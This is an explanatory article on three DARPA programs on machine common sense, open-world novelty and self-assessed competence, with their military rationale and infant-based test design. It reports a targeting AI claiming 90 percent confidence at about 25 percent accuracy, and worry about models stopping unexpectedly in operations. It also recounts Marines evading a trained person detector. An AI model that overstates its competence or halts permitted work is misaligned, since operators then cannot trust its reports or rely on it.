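# DARPA's programs on machine common sense, open-world novelty and self-assessed competence

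## What were the three programs, and what could AI do when they began?

Machine Common Sense (MCS), the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) and Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) are three research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds long-range, high-risk technical research. DARPA opened all three between October 2018 and March 2019. MCS aimed to give machines a small child's understanding of objects, people and places, along with an adult's general knowledge. SAIL-ON aimed to build systems that keep working when the rules of their surroundings change. CAML aimed to build systems that can estimate how well they will do a task and report the estimate to the people who work with them. All three programs responded to much the same complaint, that the AI of the day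 did well in the conditions its builders had prepared it for but badly outside them, often without warning.

### How a DARPA program runs

DARPA marked its sixtieth anniversary in September 2018. It works with the armed services but serves none of them directly, and according to *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, it will take risks that the services may not consider. It has no laboratories. Eric Gilliam's essay on its history points out that it depends on the university groups, companies and other contractors available to it, which DARPA calls performers. Around 2016, DARPA counted only about 220 government employees in six technical offices, including nearly 100 program managers who oversaw some 250 programs.

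DARPA's program managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government, and generally stay for three to five years. They devise programs, set milestones and oversee the teams that carry out the work. Programs also last three to five years on average, after which DARPA moves the money and people to other priorities. They end on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem, so a program's end is not evidence of success or failure.

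DARPA announced SAIL-ON, for example, in February 2019, briefed possible bidders on March 5, and on March 15 published a broad agency announcement (BAA), the public document in which the agency states a research problem and invites proposals. Full proposals were due on May 10, for a planned start on October 1. The BAA, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), divided the work into three numbered technical areas (TAs). Performers in the first would write software that confronts an AI system with unexpected changes in a setting such as a board game or driving. Performers in the second would build the systems that have to deal with those changes, with at least two teams working on each setting. A government team would handle the third, checking the results independently and running a final trial on a military application. DARPA divided the work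 this way because, it said, researchers who studied novelty usually invented both the surprises and the solutions, which meant they knew in advance what their systems would face.

DARPA funded SAIL-ON in stages, with a base phase of 18 months and two further phases of 12 months each. Performers had to price the further phases in advance, and DARPA could decline to buy them, depending on its funds and the performers' progress. MCS also had competing teams, with a separate test team to examine some of them every six months, but its yearly targets were less of a threat to their funding. In *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), DARPA wrote that the targets were not "go/no-go" criteria and that it did not intend to make them the main reason for funding decisions.

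### What AI could and could not do

By 2018 computer programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had learned by playing against itself. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten professionals at a two-player form of poker. Image classifiers were good enough for face recognition, and developers of self-driving cars had collected data from tens of millions of miles. According to DARPA, in all of the games a program could generate as much practice as it needed under rules that never changed.

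A setting of that kind is a closed world, meaning that its designers can list in advance everything that can appear in it and every rule that applies. In an open world, unforeseen things, agents or rules can appear. Ted Senator, the manager of SAIL-ON, illustrated the difference with chess in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). In the middle of a game, the board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might become to capture all the opponent's pawns. People recognize that something is new and adjust, but DARPA argued that the machines of the time would keep applying their old methods until somebody retrained them.

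In a milder problem, which researchers call distribution change, the rules stay the same and only the mix of situations differs between training and use. A car that has learned from millions of miles on ordinary roads may do poorly on a muddy track because the patterns it learned no longer fit what its cameras pick up, even though the physics and the goal are the same. The usual remedy was to collect more data. Senator thought that was impractical for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory and keep meeting conditions nobody has recorded.

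DARPA also reviewed older approaches and judged each inadequate. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to keep up to date. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt past solutions to new problems, but in practice it retrieved them unchanged. Transfer learning, in which engineers reuse what a system learned on one task for another, took careful work before deployment and did not help the system afterwards. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced systems that could fail after changes to an input too small for a person to notice. DARPA gave some credit to open-set classifiers, which can, for example, flag a letter among images of digits, but objected that they worked only on well-defined tasks and could not handle a change of goal or environment. The agency wrote this list to justify a new program and gave no failure rates,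 so the list is better evidence of what DARPA thought was missing than of how often systems failed.

For common sense, at least, researchers had a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, had built it from 113,000 multiple-choice questions. One question describes a woman who sits down at a piano on stage and asks what happens next. Of the four answers, only the one in which she nervously sets her fingers on the keys makes sense. While DARPA was preparing the MCS announcement, the best models scored about 55 percent, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense*; guessing would score 25 percent. Dave Gunning, who managed MCS, told Defense One that 90 percent would be desirable and that he hoped for 70 to 75 percent by the end of the program.

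Whether to rely on a system depends on its calibration as well as its accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between a system's reported confidence and how often it is right. For example, a car that reports 90 percent confidence each time it classifies a shape ahead as a person is well calibrated if it is right in about 90 of every 100 such cases, and overconfident if it is right in 70. Calibration is separate from skill. A mediocre classifier that reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is well calibrated, and its operator at least knows how often to expect errors.

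### The programs and their place in AI Next

On September 7, 2018, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next. DARPA (2018) described it as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs. Walker, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that covered all of the agency's AI investments. DARPA divided the history of AI into waves. The first was hand-written rules, and the second was statistical learning from large amounts of data. AI Next was meant to bring a third, in which machines adapt to their context. The agency promised several BAAs within twelve months, and those for MCS, CAML and SAIL-ON all appeared within six and a half months.

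MCS came first. DARPA's Information Innovation Office announced it on October 11, 2018, in *Teaching Machines Common Sense Reasoning* (DARPA, 2018), and published the BAA eight days later. Gunning's favorite example was whether an elephant fits through a doorway, a question people answer at once without calculating. The program followed two strategies. One set of teams would build models that learn from experience and match an 18-month-old child's ability to reason about objects, agents and places. Another would build systems that learn from the Web and answer questions with the general knowledge of an average American adult. Matt Turek and Howard Shrobe reportedly managed MCS after Gunning. Turek was the office's deputy director by 2024 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024).

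The other two programs belonged to the Defense Sciences Office. CAML was the earlier of the two. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, presented it on January 31, 2019, and the BAA followed on February 19. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), she gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that in such conditions it tells people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99 percent accuracy, but fewer than 100 attempts. One mistake in about 100 tries could reflect a true error rate of around 5 percent, which is still below the first car's 10 percent, so the second car looks better on the numbers alone. The bigger problem with its short record is that it may include few odd cases, such as a pedestrian behind an umbrella. By March 2023 Lael Rudd was the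 project lead, according to *CAML* (2023), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

SAIL-ON, which Senator managed, was the most theoretical of the three. DARPA wanted systems that respond well to novelty, but it also wanted a science of novelty, with an agreed way to describe the kinds of change that can occur and to measure how hard each one is for a machine. DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions.

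| Program | Failure addressed | Ability sought | Form of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCS | Systems lack background knowledge that people take for granted | Reason about the physical and social world like an infant; answer everyday questions like an adult | Computer versions of infant experiments; question-answering benchmarks |
| SAIL-ON | Systems keep using old methods after their world has changed | Recognize a change, work out what it is, and adapt | Other teams' software introduces changes during a task |
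| CAML | Systems cannot report how likely they are to succeed in given conditions | Estimate competence and express it in terms people understand | Evaluators compare the system's statements about its competence with its performance |

MCS was planned to run for 48 months from June 2019, to about the middle of 2023, and SAIL-ON for 42 months from October 2019, to the end of March 2023. CAML was planned as three years of research and one of demonstrations. Its first contracts date from September and October 2019, according to a transcription of DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, so the four years would have ended in the autumn of 2023. The actual end dates are less clear. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* and DARPA's *CAML* list the programs as complete but give no date, and DARPA's *MCS* has no such notice. One university's small CAML grant ended in November 2022, according to Arizona Board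 of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*, but that is weak evidence of when the whole program ended.

### How the three abilities differ

The programs' goals overlap. DARPA expected common sense to help a system adapt to new situations, which is close to SAIL-ON's aim. Common sense also gives a system the expectations it needs to recognize something as odd. But success on one program's tests would not have implied success on another's. An 18-month-old who stares when a ball seems to pass through a wall, for example, cannot play chess under any rules, old or new.

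In DARPA's announcement of SAIL-ON, Senator lists four things a system must do: recognize that the world has changed, characterize the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world. Recognizing a change and responding to it are the easiest to separate. A chess program can easily detect a change when a rook moves diagonally, because that move is not on its list of legal moves. But it may still be unable to infer the new rule, revalue its own rooks and find good moves with them. The SAIL-ON plan therefore called for separate scores for detecting a change and for responding to it. A system can also cope with a change it hasn't noticed. For example, a robot that constantly corrects its steering may hold its course after one wheel loses grip, without detecting that anything has changed.

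Suppose the chess program does adapt and starts winning again. Its operator may still want to know whether it will win four games in ten or seven, and whether that rate would hold on a larger board. To answer, the program needs a record of how it performed under past conditions and a way to judge how closely the current ones resemble them. CAML aimed to develop this ability, which can be useful even in a system that cannot adapt. If a drone cannot fly safely in fog but correctly reports that it would probably fail, its operator can keep it on the ground.

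## Why does the military want machines that handle surprise and know their limits?

Unlike fog, an enemy can study a drone and change tactics to defeat it. When DARPA announced SAIL-ON, it listed conditions that troops commonly face and AI systems handle badly. It put an adversary's surprise actions first, ahead of weather and unfamiliar terrain. The Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted them, included jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure.

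Senator doubted that anyone could collect enough data for off-road vehicles, and he had even stronger doubts about autonomous systems in the air and at sea. Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives some reasons. A car company can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from any angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to get. The armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, which nobody needed before. Developers can generate artificial images to fill the gaps, but they still have to guess what the next war will look like.

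Testing has the same problem. Ten factors such as weather, light and viewing angle, with five settings each, give almost ten million combinations, and that count excludes anything the testers did not think of. DARPA therefore told SAIL-ON bidders that it preferred software that generates changes unpredictably to software that picks from a large set of prepared cases.

If a machine fails during an engagement, there is no time to retrain it. DARPA wanted SAIL-ON systems to observe a situation, orient to it, decide and act by themselves, a cycle the military calls the "OODA loop". Until machines can do that, the operator has to decide how far to rely on them. In its statement on CAML, DARPA pointed out that a machine's competence changes with weather and light, but its human partners get no notice of the change. Zhou wanted systems that would help people decide when to let a machine work alone,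 when to supervise it, and which machine to send. Without that information, operators may trust a machine in conditions where it fails or leave it unused when it would have done well.

Each step of this argument is plausible, but DARPA cited no military failure in either announcement. It could have cited some, and others happened later.

### Three failures

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US batteries of Patriot, the Army's main air- and missile-defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles,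 and the other two were the shootdowns of the friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's software and procedures were a poor match for the conditions. Patriot worked largely automatically, as it would have to under a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It hit two coalition aircraft by mistake, about one per 20,000 flights, but those two made up 18 percent of its engagements. (The error rate per observation was even lower, since the Board thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.) When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a classifier can be almost always right and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

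Army testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix the fault, and crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's organizational culture instead emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

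Of the three abilities DARPA wanted, self-assessment would have helped most here. An estimate of how often Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles in crowded airspace would have given crews a reason to hold fire. But the Army already had some of that information and could have passed it on without a smarter machine. The Board also blamed the radio equipment that tells friend from foe, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and the weak data links that left a battery "very much alone." Patriot is good evidence for the last step of DARPA's argument, about misplaced trust, but weaker evidence that the remedy had to be a new kind of AI.

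The Air Force provides a clearer example. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. Its developers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. On the new data, its accuracy was about 25 percent, but its confidence was 90 percent. An officer who believed the program would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 judgments but would have gotten about 75. Simpson blamed the training data and considered the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

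The program lacked self-assessment, particularly calibration. It also failed at the first part of novelty handling, since it apparently did not detect that its view of the world had changed, even though the missiles and the task were the same. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or trials, so the two percentages are best treated as rough, but later Pentagon figures suggest a similar problem. Air Force Times reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The overall score of 60 percent would therefore have misled anyone using the system in bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and Maven may have improved since.

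The surprise in both of those cases was accidental, but Marines deliberately created one in a test that Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. A team from DARPA's Squad X program, which developed technology for infantry squads, had spent six days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. The robot then stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win, DARPA's Phil Root explains in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *US Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. Eight Marines took part, according to Business Insider. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard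 box* reports that they worked out how to evade the detector within a day.

The detector lacked common sense. A small child knows that boxes do not giggle and fir trees do not walk, and would look for the person inside. The detector had learned what walking people look like to a camera, which did not help once the Marines stopped looking that way. A confidence score for each detection would not have helped much either, because the detector found no person to score. It would have needed a more general alarm for anything odd in the scene. The story is an anecdote that Root told Scharre, and the Marines were playing a game in the open against a research prototype. But it supports DARPA's first step and gives an idea of the pace, since the Marines took one day to defeat a system that had been trained for six.

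### What US policy requires

US policy already requires some of what the DARPA programs sought. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced the 2012 rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive sets requirements for all autonomous weapons but, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, prohibits no particular weapon.

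One requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not oblige a person to approve every shot. Another is realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must also break off or get further input from an operator. A machine can check limits of time and area with a clock and a navigation system. Checking whether the object ahead is still the kind of target the commander had in mind is much harder, and a weapon that cannot do this may break the rule without any sign that it has.

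The directive also applies the department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles to AI in weapons. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be reliable, a system must have explicit, well-defined uses and pass tests within them. To be governable, it must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off when it misbehaves. The reliability principle fits a closed world best, since SAIL-ON is concerned with situations outside a system's defined uses.

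These rules may be about to change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticized people for using competing definitions of "autonomous weapons" interchangeably. The 90 days ended on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

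### The dispute of 2026

Nearly all of this policy predates the military's use of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2025 the Air Force was testing AI that drew up plans of attack. The plans came faster and in greater numbers, but some would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a case in which the AI matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon but failed to account for cloudy weather. A general named Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future," though he expected the error rate to fall. Breaking Defense (2025) remarked that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

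The dispute became public in February 2026, when the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, insisted that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that current frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. His statement contains no error rates or test results.

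Two days later OpenAI announced its own agreement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company ruled out the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and argued that its models could not power them anyway because they would run only in the cloud, not on the weapon. But the contract only forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ..." and Directive 3000.09 does not require human control in every case. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to the policies as they stood at signing, and that its own safety software and staff give further protection. The argument about the cloud also depends on what counts as a weapon. The CSIS analysis would treat the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, and a model in a data center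 can be part of that chain.

In the statements quoted here, the Pentagon does not claim that current models can be trusted to fire on their own. In June an official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems," but that relying exclusively on AI would pose serious moral and legal dilemmas. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

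Meanwhile the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations in August, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Both Amodei and Hegseth were worried about unreliable models, but Amodei feared that a model would act wrongly, while Hegseth feared that it would stop when a commander needed it. The ruling did not settle whether any model is accurate enough for a weapon.

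### Objections to the military argument

The simplest objection is that human supervision may be enough. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. Human supervision is cheaper than inventing a new kind of AI, and it is available now.

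Patriot already had human supervisors. Hawley says they relied too much on the machine, a failing he calls automation bias and traces to years of decisions about design, training and staffing. Better training can reduce it. The volume of work is a harder problem. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, according to White House figures in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a warning that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. One strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Decoder's account points to an aging database and an overlooked note that the building was a school, so the strike is not clear evidence of a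 mistake by AI. But if a person was behind every decision, as the Pentagon says, that was not enough to prevent the strike. A reliable signal of which few of a day's 340 cases need a second look would make supervision more effective, though it would not have caught an unnoticed error in the data.

A second worry is that a machine may hand back control when the operator is least able to take it. A Patriot crew under missile attack has very little time, and an operator who has not been following the situation cannot take over sensibly. If a machine is right about a confusing contact 70 percent of the time and a hurried operator is right 60 percent of the time, handing over makes things worse, even if the machine's low confidence is justified. The directive's other option is to break off, which is fairly safe for an attack drone but may be fatal for a battery with a missile coming at it.

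This objection seems right, and it limits where self-assessment is useful during a fight. But much of what Zhou described happens earlier, when a commander is choosing which machine to send and how closely to watch it. The objection also supports SAIL-ON's more ambitious goal of a machine that adapts and carries on.

Finally, an enemy may learn to make the machine stop when it has no need to. The Marines took a day to find out what the detector would miss, and a similar group could presumably learn what makes a more cautious machine stop and request help. Painting trucks in strange patterns might be enough to send a column of drones home. Raising the threshold for flagging something as unfamiliar would make this harder, but the machine would then miss more real surprises. Designers can soften the trade-off by having the machine report anything odd while it continues with the safe parts of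 its task, since operators would want to know about a strangely painted truck. But too many such reports could lead operators to ignore them, and they would again have to guess when to trust the machine. The directive's requirement to test against adversaries who adapt suits this problem, provided that testers try to trigger needless stops and reports as well as targeting errors.

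## How did research on infants become a test plan for machines?

DARPA wanted to give machines the common sense that the Marines' detector lacked, and to check whether they had it, so it turned to psychologists who study infants. Their experiments provided a list of things that children understand by 18 months and a way to test for most of them without words.

### Why start with a child?

A few days before DARPA invited proposals for MCS, Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) explained why he thought earlier attempts to give machines common sense had failed. The most notable was Cyc, a 35-year effort to write common sense by hand in formal logic. Gunning called Cyc impressive but did not think it had become generally useful. Logical symbols either apply or don't, so they never quite match human concepts, and questions in ordinary English never quite match the symbols. Developers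 also had to tailor Cyc to each application and found it hard to understand.

The newer approach was to let a program collect facts from the Web. Tom Mitchell's Never Ending Language Learning system (NELL) had been reading web pages around the clock since January 2010. It started with hundreds of categories and relations and 10 to 15 examples of each, and by 2018 it had gathered 120 million beliefs, including that the Maple Leafs had won the Stanley Cup. This was much faster than writing rules by hand, but Gunning thought NELL handled meaning too shallowly to do more than look up answers. People also rarely write down what is obvious, which is a problem for any program that learns common sense by reading.

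Gunning thought both approaches lacked concepts grounded in perception and movement. On this view, people can answer his question about the elephant and the doorway immediately because they simulate the scene in their minds. Children build such concepts by watching and handling things, and neural networks had begun to do something similar with video. A network can learn to predict what happens next in a video without human labels, because the later frames show whether each prediction was right. Facebook researchers had trained a network this way to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall.

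Gunning's criticism of the older systems is more convincing than his case for modeling machines on children. Predicting how a block tower will fall takes far less understanding than an 18-month-old has, and he had no example of a machine that had gained broad common sense by learning as a child does. The program's other teams would build systems that learned from the Web, which gave it an alternative if the child-based approach failed.

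### Core knowledge

The plan is based on core knowledge theory, which Elizabeth Spelke, Susan Carey, Katherine Kinzler and others developed in psychology. According to the theory, infants have a few early systems for reasoning about basic matters such as objects and agents, and later learning builds on them. In *Core systems in human cognition* (2007), Kinzler and Spelke contrast this view with two extremes, a mind that is a single general-purpose learner and a mind made of hundreds of specialized devices.

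Three principles govern the system for objects, and Spelke (1994) had already stated them in much the same form:

- Cohesion: an object moves as a connected, bounded whole. Someone who lifts a cup by the handle gets the whole cup.
- Continuity: an object moves on a connected, unobstructed path. A ball cannot jump across a room or pass through a wall.
- Contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

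Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently but do not expect them to follow these principles. A person can start walking without a push, for example. Another system represents places, mainly by the geometry of the surfaces around the child. Disoriented young children use the shape of a room to work out which way they are facing, and under some conditions they fail to use a colored wall that would help.

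Each system also has characteristic limits. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at a time. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Carey, two familiar objects of different shape and color appeared alternately from behind a single screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants reacted the same way whether they saw one object or two, though an adult would have been sure there were two. Such limits help psychologists recognize the same system across ages, cultures and species.

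Psychologists have counted the systems differently over time. Spelke listed four domains in 1994. In 2007 she and Kinzler described four systems and hints of a fifth, and in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) she counts at least six. Gunning's paper also lists six: objects, agents, places, number, forms (geometry) and social beings. MCS used the first three, which Gunning considered especially important. He thought that reasoning about objects also gives children a basis for understanding causes, and that reasoning about agents leads them to understand other minds.

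### From a baby's gaze to a machine's signal

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In one experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle, so that only the two ends were visible. Once the infants grew bored and looked less, Kellman and Spelke removed the block and showed, in turn, one connected rod and two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had assumed that the rod continued behind the block should find the two pieces more surprising and look at them longer.

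When the rod had stood still, infants looked equally long at both displays, so they had apparently assumed neither a whole rod nor a broken one. This result surprised the researchers because it conflicted with theories based on how adults see. When the two ends had moved back and forth together, the infants' looking times showed that they had taken the rod to be connected.

In a violation of expectation (VOE) test, psychologists use the same measure with an event that breaks a rule. In a classic setup from Andréa Aguiar and Renée Baillargeon's work with infants of two and a half months, an object passes behind two barriers with a gap between them. If the object disappears behind the first barrier and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap, it violates continuity. If infants look longer at this version, that is evidence that they expected to see the object in the gap.

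Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues at DeepMind turned this setup into a test for machines in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). They made videos of a ball that rolls behind two pillars. In the impossible version, the ball is invisible when it should be crossing the gap between them. A model has no gaze to measure, but if it predicts what comes next, researchers can calculate its surprise from the probability *p* it assigned to what then happened, commonly as −log₂ *p*. If a model assigns a 90 percent chance to the ball appearing in the gap, its surprise is about 0.15 bits if the ball appears and about 3.3 bits if it doesn't. A model that understands continuity should be more surprised by the impossible video than by the possible one.

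However, a missing ball might simply be unusual, so Piloto and colleagues also made control videos in which a large block fills the gap between the pillars. The ball is visible only in the same places as in the impossible video, but it breaks no rule. These controls let researchers separate surprise at a violation from surprise at an unusual pattern of sightings.

Researchers have converted experiments about agents in a similar way. In one, infants of 9 and 13 months expected an actor to reach for the toy she had preferred before, and they looked longer when she reached for the other toy. They had no such expectation of a different actor. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, built by another group of MCS evaluators, recreates such experiments in a simulated grid world. The machine watches an agent and must then judge what the agent does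 in a new scene.

### Milestones and yearly targets

Gunning's chart lists about 25 milestones for children from birth to 18 months, with supporting studies. The milestones for objects include learning that they persist while briefly out of sight and that they fall without support under their center of mass. Those for agents include learning that they have goals, act efficiently and know only what they can see. For places, children learn to navigate by the distances and directions of stable surfaces. Gunning advised readers to imagine error bars on the ages and on the way he had divided up the abilities.

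DARPA planned tests at three levels. The first is prediction, in which a model watches a scene and signals whether the next event violates its expectations. The second is learning from experience, in which it must learn the properties of a new object, agent or place. The third is problem solving, in which it must use its knowledge to complete a task. For example, a model might first flag a ball that vanishes, then learn how a new kind of ball rolls, and finally find a ball behind a screen.

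DARPA set the targets as the share of milestones on which a model should match human performance at each level:

| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

For a list of 25 milestones, the final target for prediction would be 20. DARPA let models acquire the abilities in a different order from children, as long as they had those of an 18-month-old at the end. Each team needed experts in both AI and developmental psychology. Teams could build knowledge into their models, let the models learn everything from scratch, or combine the two. They could also propose new experiments with infants where the psychology was too vague to guide a model's design.

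### The design of PIAGET

Psychologists worked with engineers at the contractor CACI to turn the milestones into tests. They named the result the Psychometric Intelligent Agent Graphical Environment and Testbed, or PIAGET, also the surname of a famous Swiss child psychologist. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes the design. At the time of writing, the team had built eight VOE tasks. It expected the program to end in 2024, later than DARPA had planned, with about 40 tasks of various kinds.

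The spatiotemporal continuity task resembles the experiment with two pillars. An object moves straight across the scene, crosses it while coming closer or going farther away, or flies in along an arc and lands. In half of the trials it moves normally. In the other half, the implausible trials, it vanishes for a moment and reappears where it should be by then. Half of the trials have no screens. The rest have two, which rise at the start to show that nothing is behind them, and in the implausible trials the object doesn't appear between them. Half of the trials use an object from the training scenes, and half use one the machine has never seen.

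The trials cover every combination of settings, which psychologists call a factorial design. Here, 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 settings give 24 kinds of trial. The team generated 50 test sets for a design of this type. It kept surface features such as wall colors and floor textures the same within each set and varied them between sets. With one video of each kind per set, the continuity task would have 1,200 videos. An odd floor texture in one set would therefore be unlikely to decide the result.

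The team also restricted the training material. It gave the performers software that generated scenes in the test environment, but only plausible ones, with only some of the shapes, sizes and movements that would appear in the test. The team wanted to approximate the situation of infants, who arrive at a laboratory with months of experience of the world but none of the experiment. If machines could have practiced on thousands of vanishing objects labeled "implausible," they might have learned to spot the visual trick without learning anything about how objects move. Performers could still train on any other data they liked.

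The design helps distinguish machines that have the same overall score. Suppose one machine is always right when there are no screens but guesses when there are. Another is always right about familiar objects but guesses about new ones, and a third catches every violation but also calls half of the normal scenes implausible. A leaderboard would rank all three equal at 75 percent, but their builders need to fix different problems. The first machine may lose track of hidden objects, the second fails to generalize, and the third raises too many false alarms.

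The third case resembles what happened. All the systems that Moore and colleagues evaluated were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than the reverse. In military use, this bias would cause needless warnings. The team could also measure how often a system rated a scene plausible when very little happened in it, and adjust for that tendency.

A similar design for testing object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight, includes objects that vanish and objects that appear from nowhere. Infants are better at noticing disappearances, while adults are better at noticing appearances, so researchers can use the results to ask how childlike a machine is. Two machines with equal scores could resemble people of different ages.

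The team planned interactive tests of some of the same concepts. In the passive test of object permanence, a machine watches an object go behind a screen and should signal a violation if the object is then gone. In the interactive test, it sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and must move to the correct side of the room. To do this, it has to represent the reward as still existing, remember where it went and act on that memory.

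Children can pass one version of a test and fail the other. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle. But two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object ignore an obstacle in its path and reach for the place where it would otherwise have landed. A machine that flagged the impossible fall and then searched in the wrong place would match children on both tests but be of little use as a robot. "As good as a child" is therefore an ambiguous target unless the evaluators name the task.

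### Disputes over the infant evidence

Psychologists disagree about whether core knowledge is innate. Spelke writes that the core systems are "functional at birth." Her best evidence comes from newborns and from newly hatched chicks, which show some of the same abilities with objects. Chicks are especially useful because researchers can control everything they have seen, which they cannot do with a baby. Other psychologists doubt that the systems are so separate and think they interact from the beginning of life.

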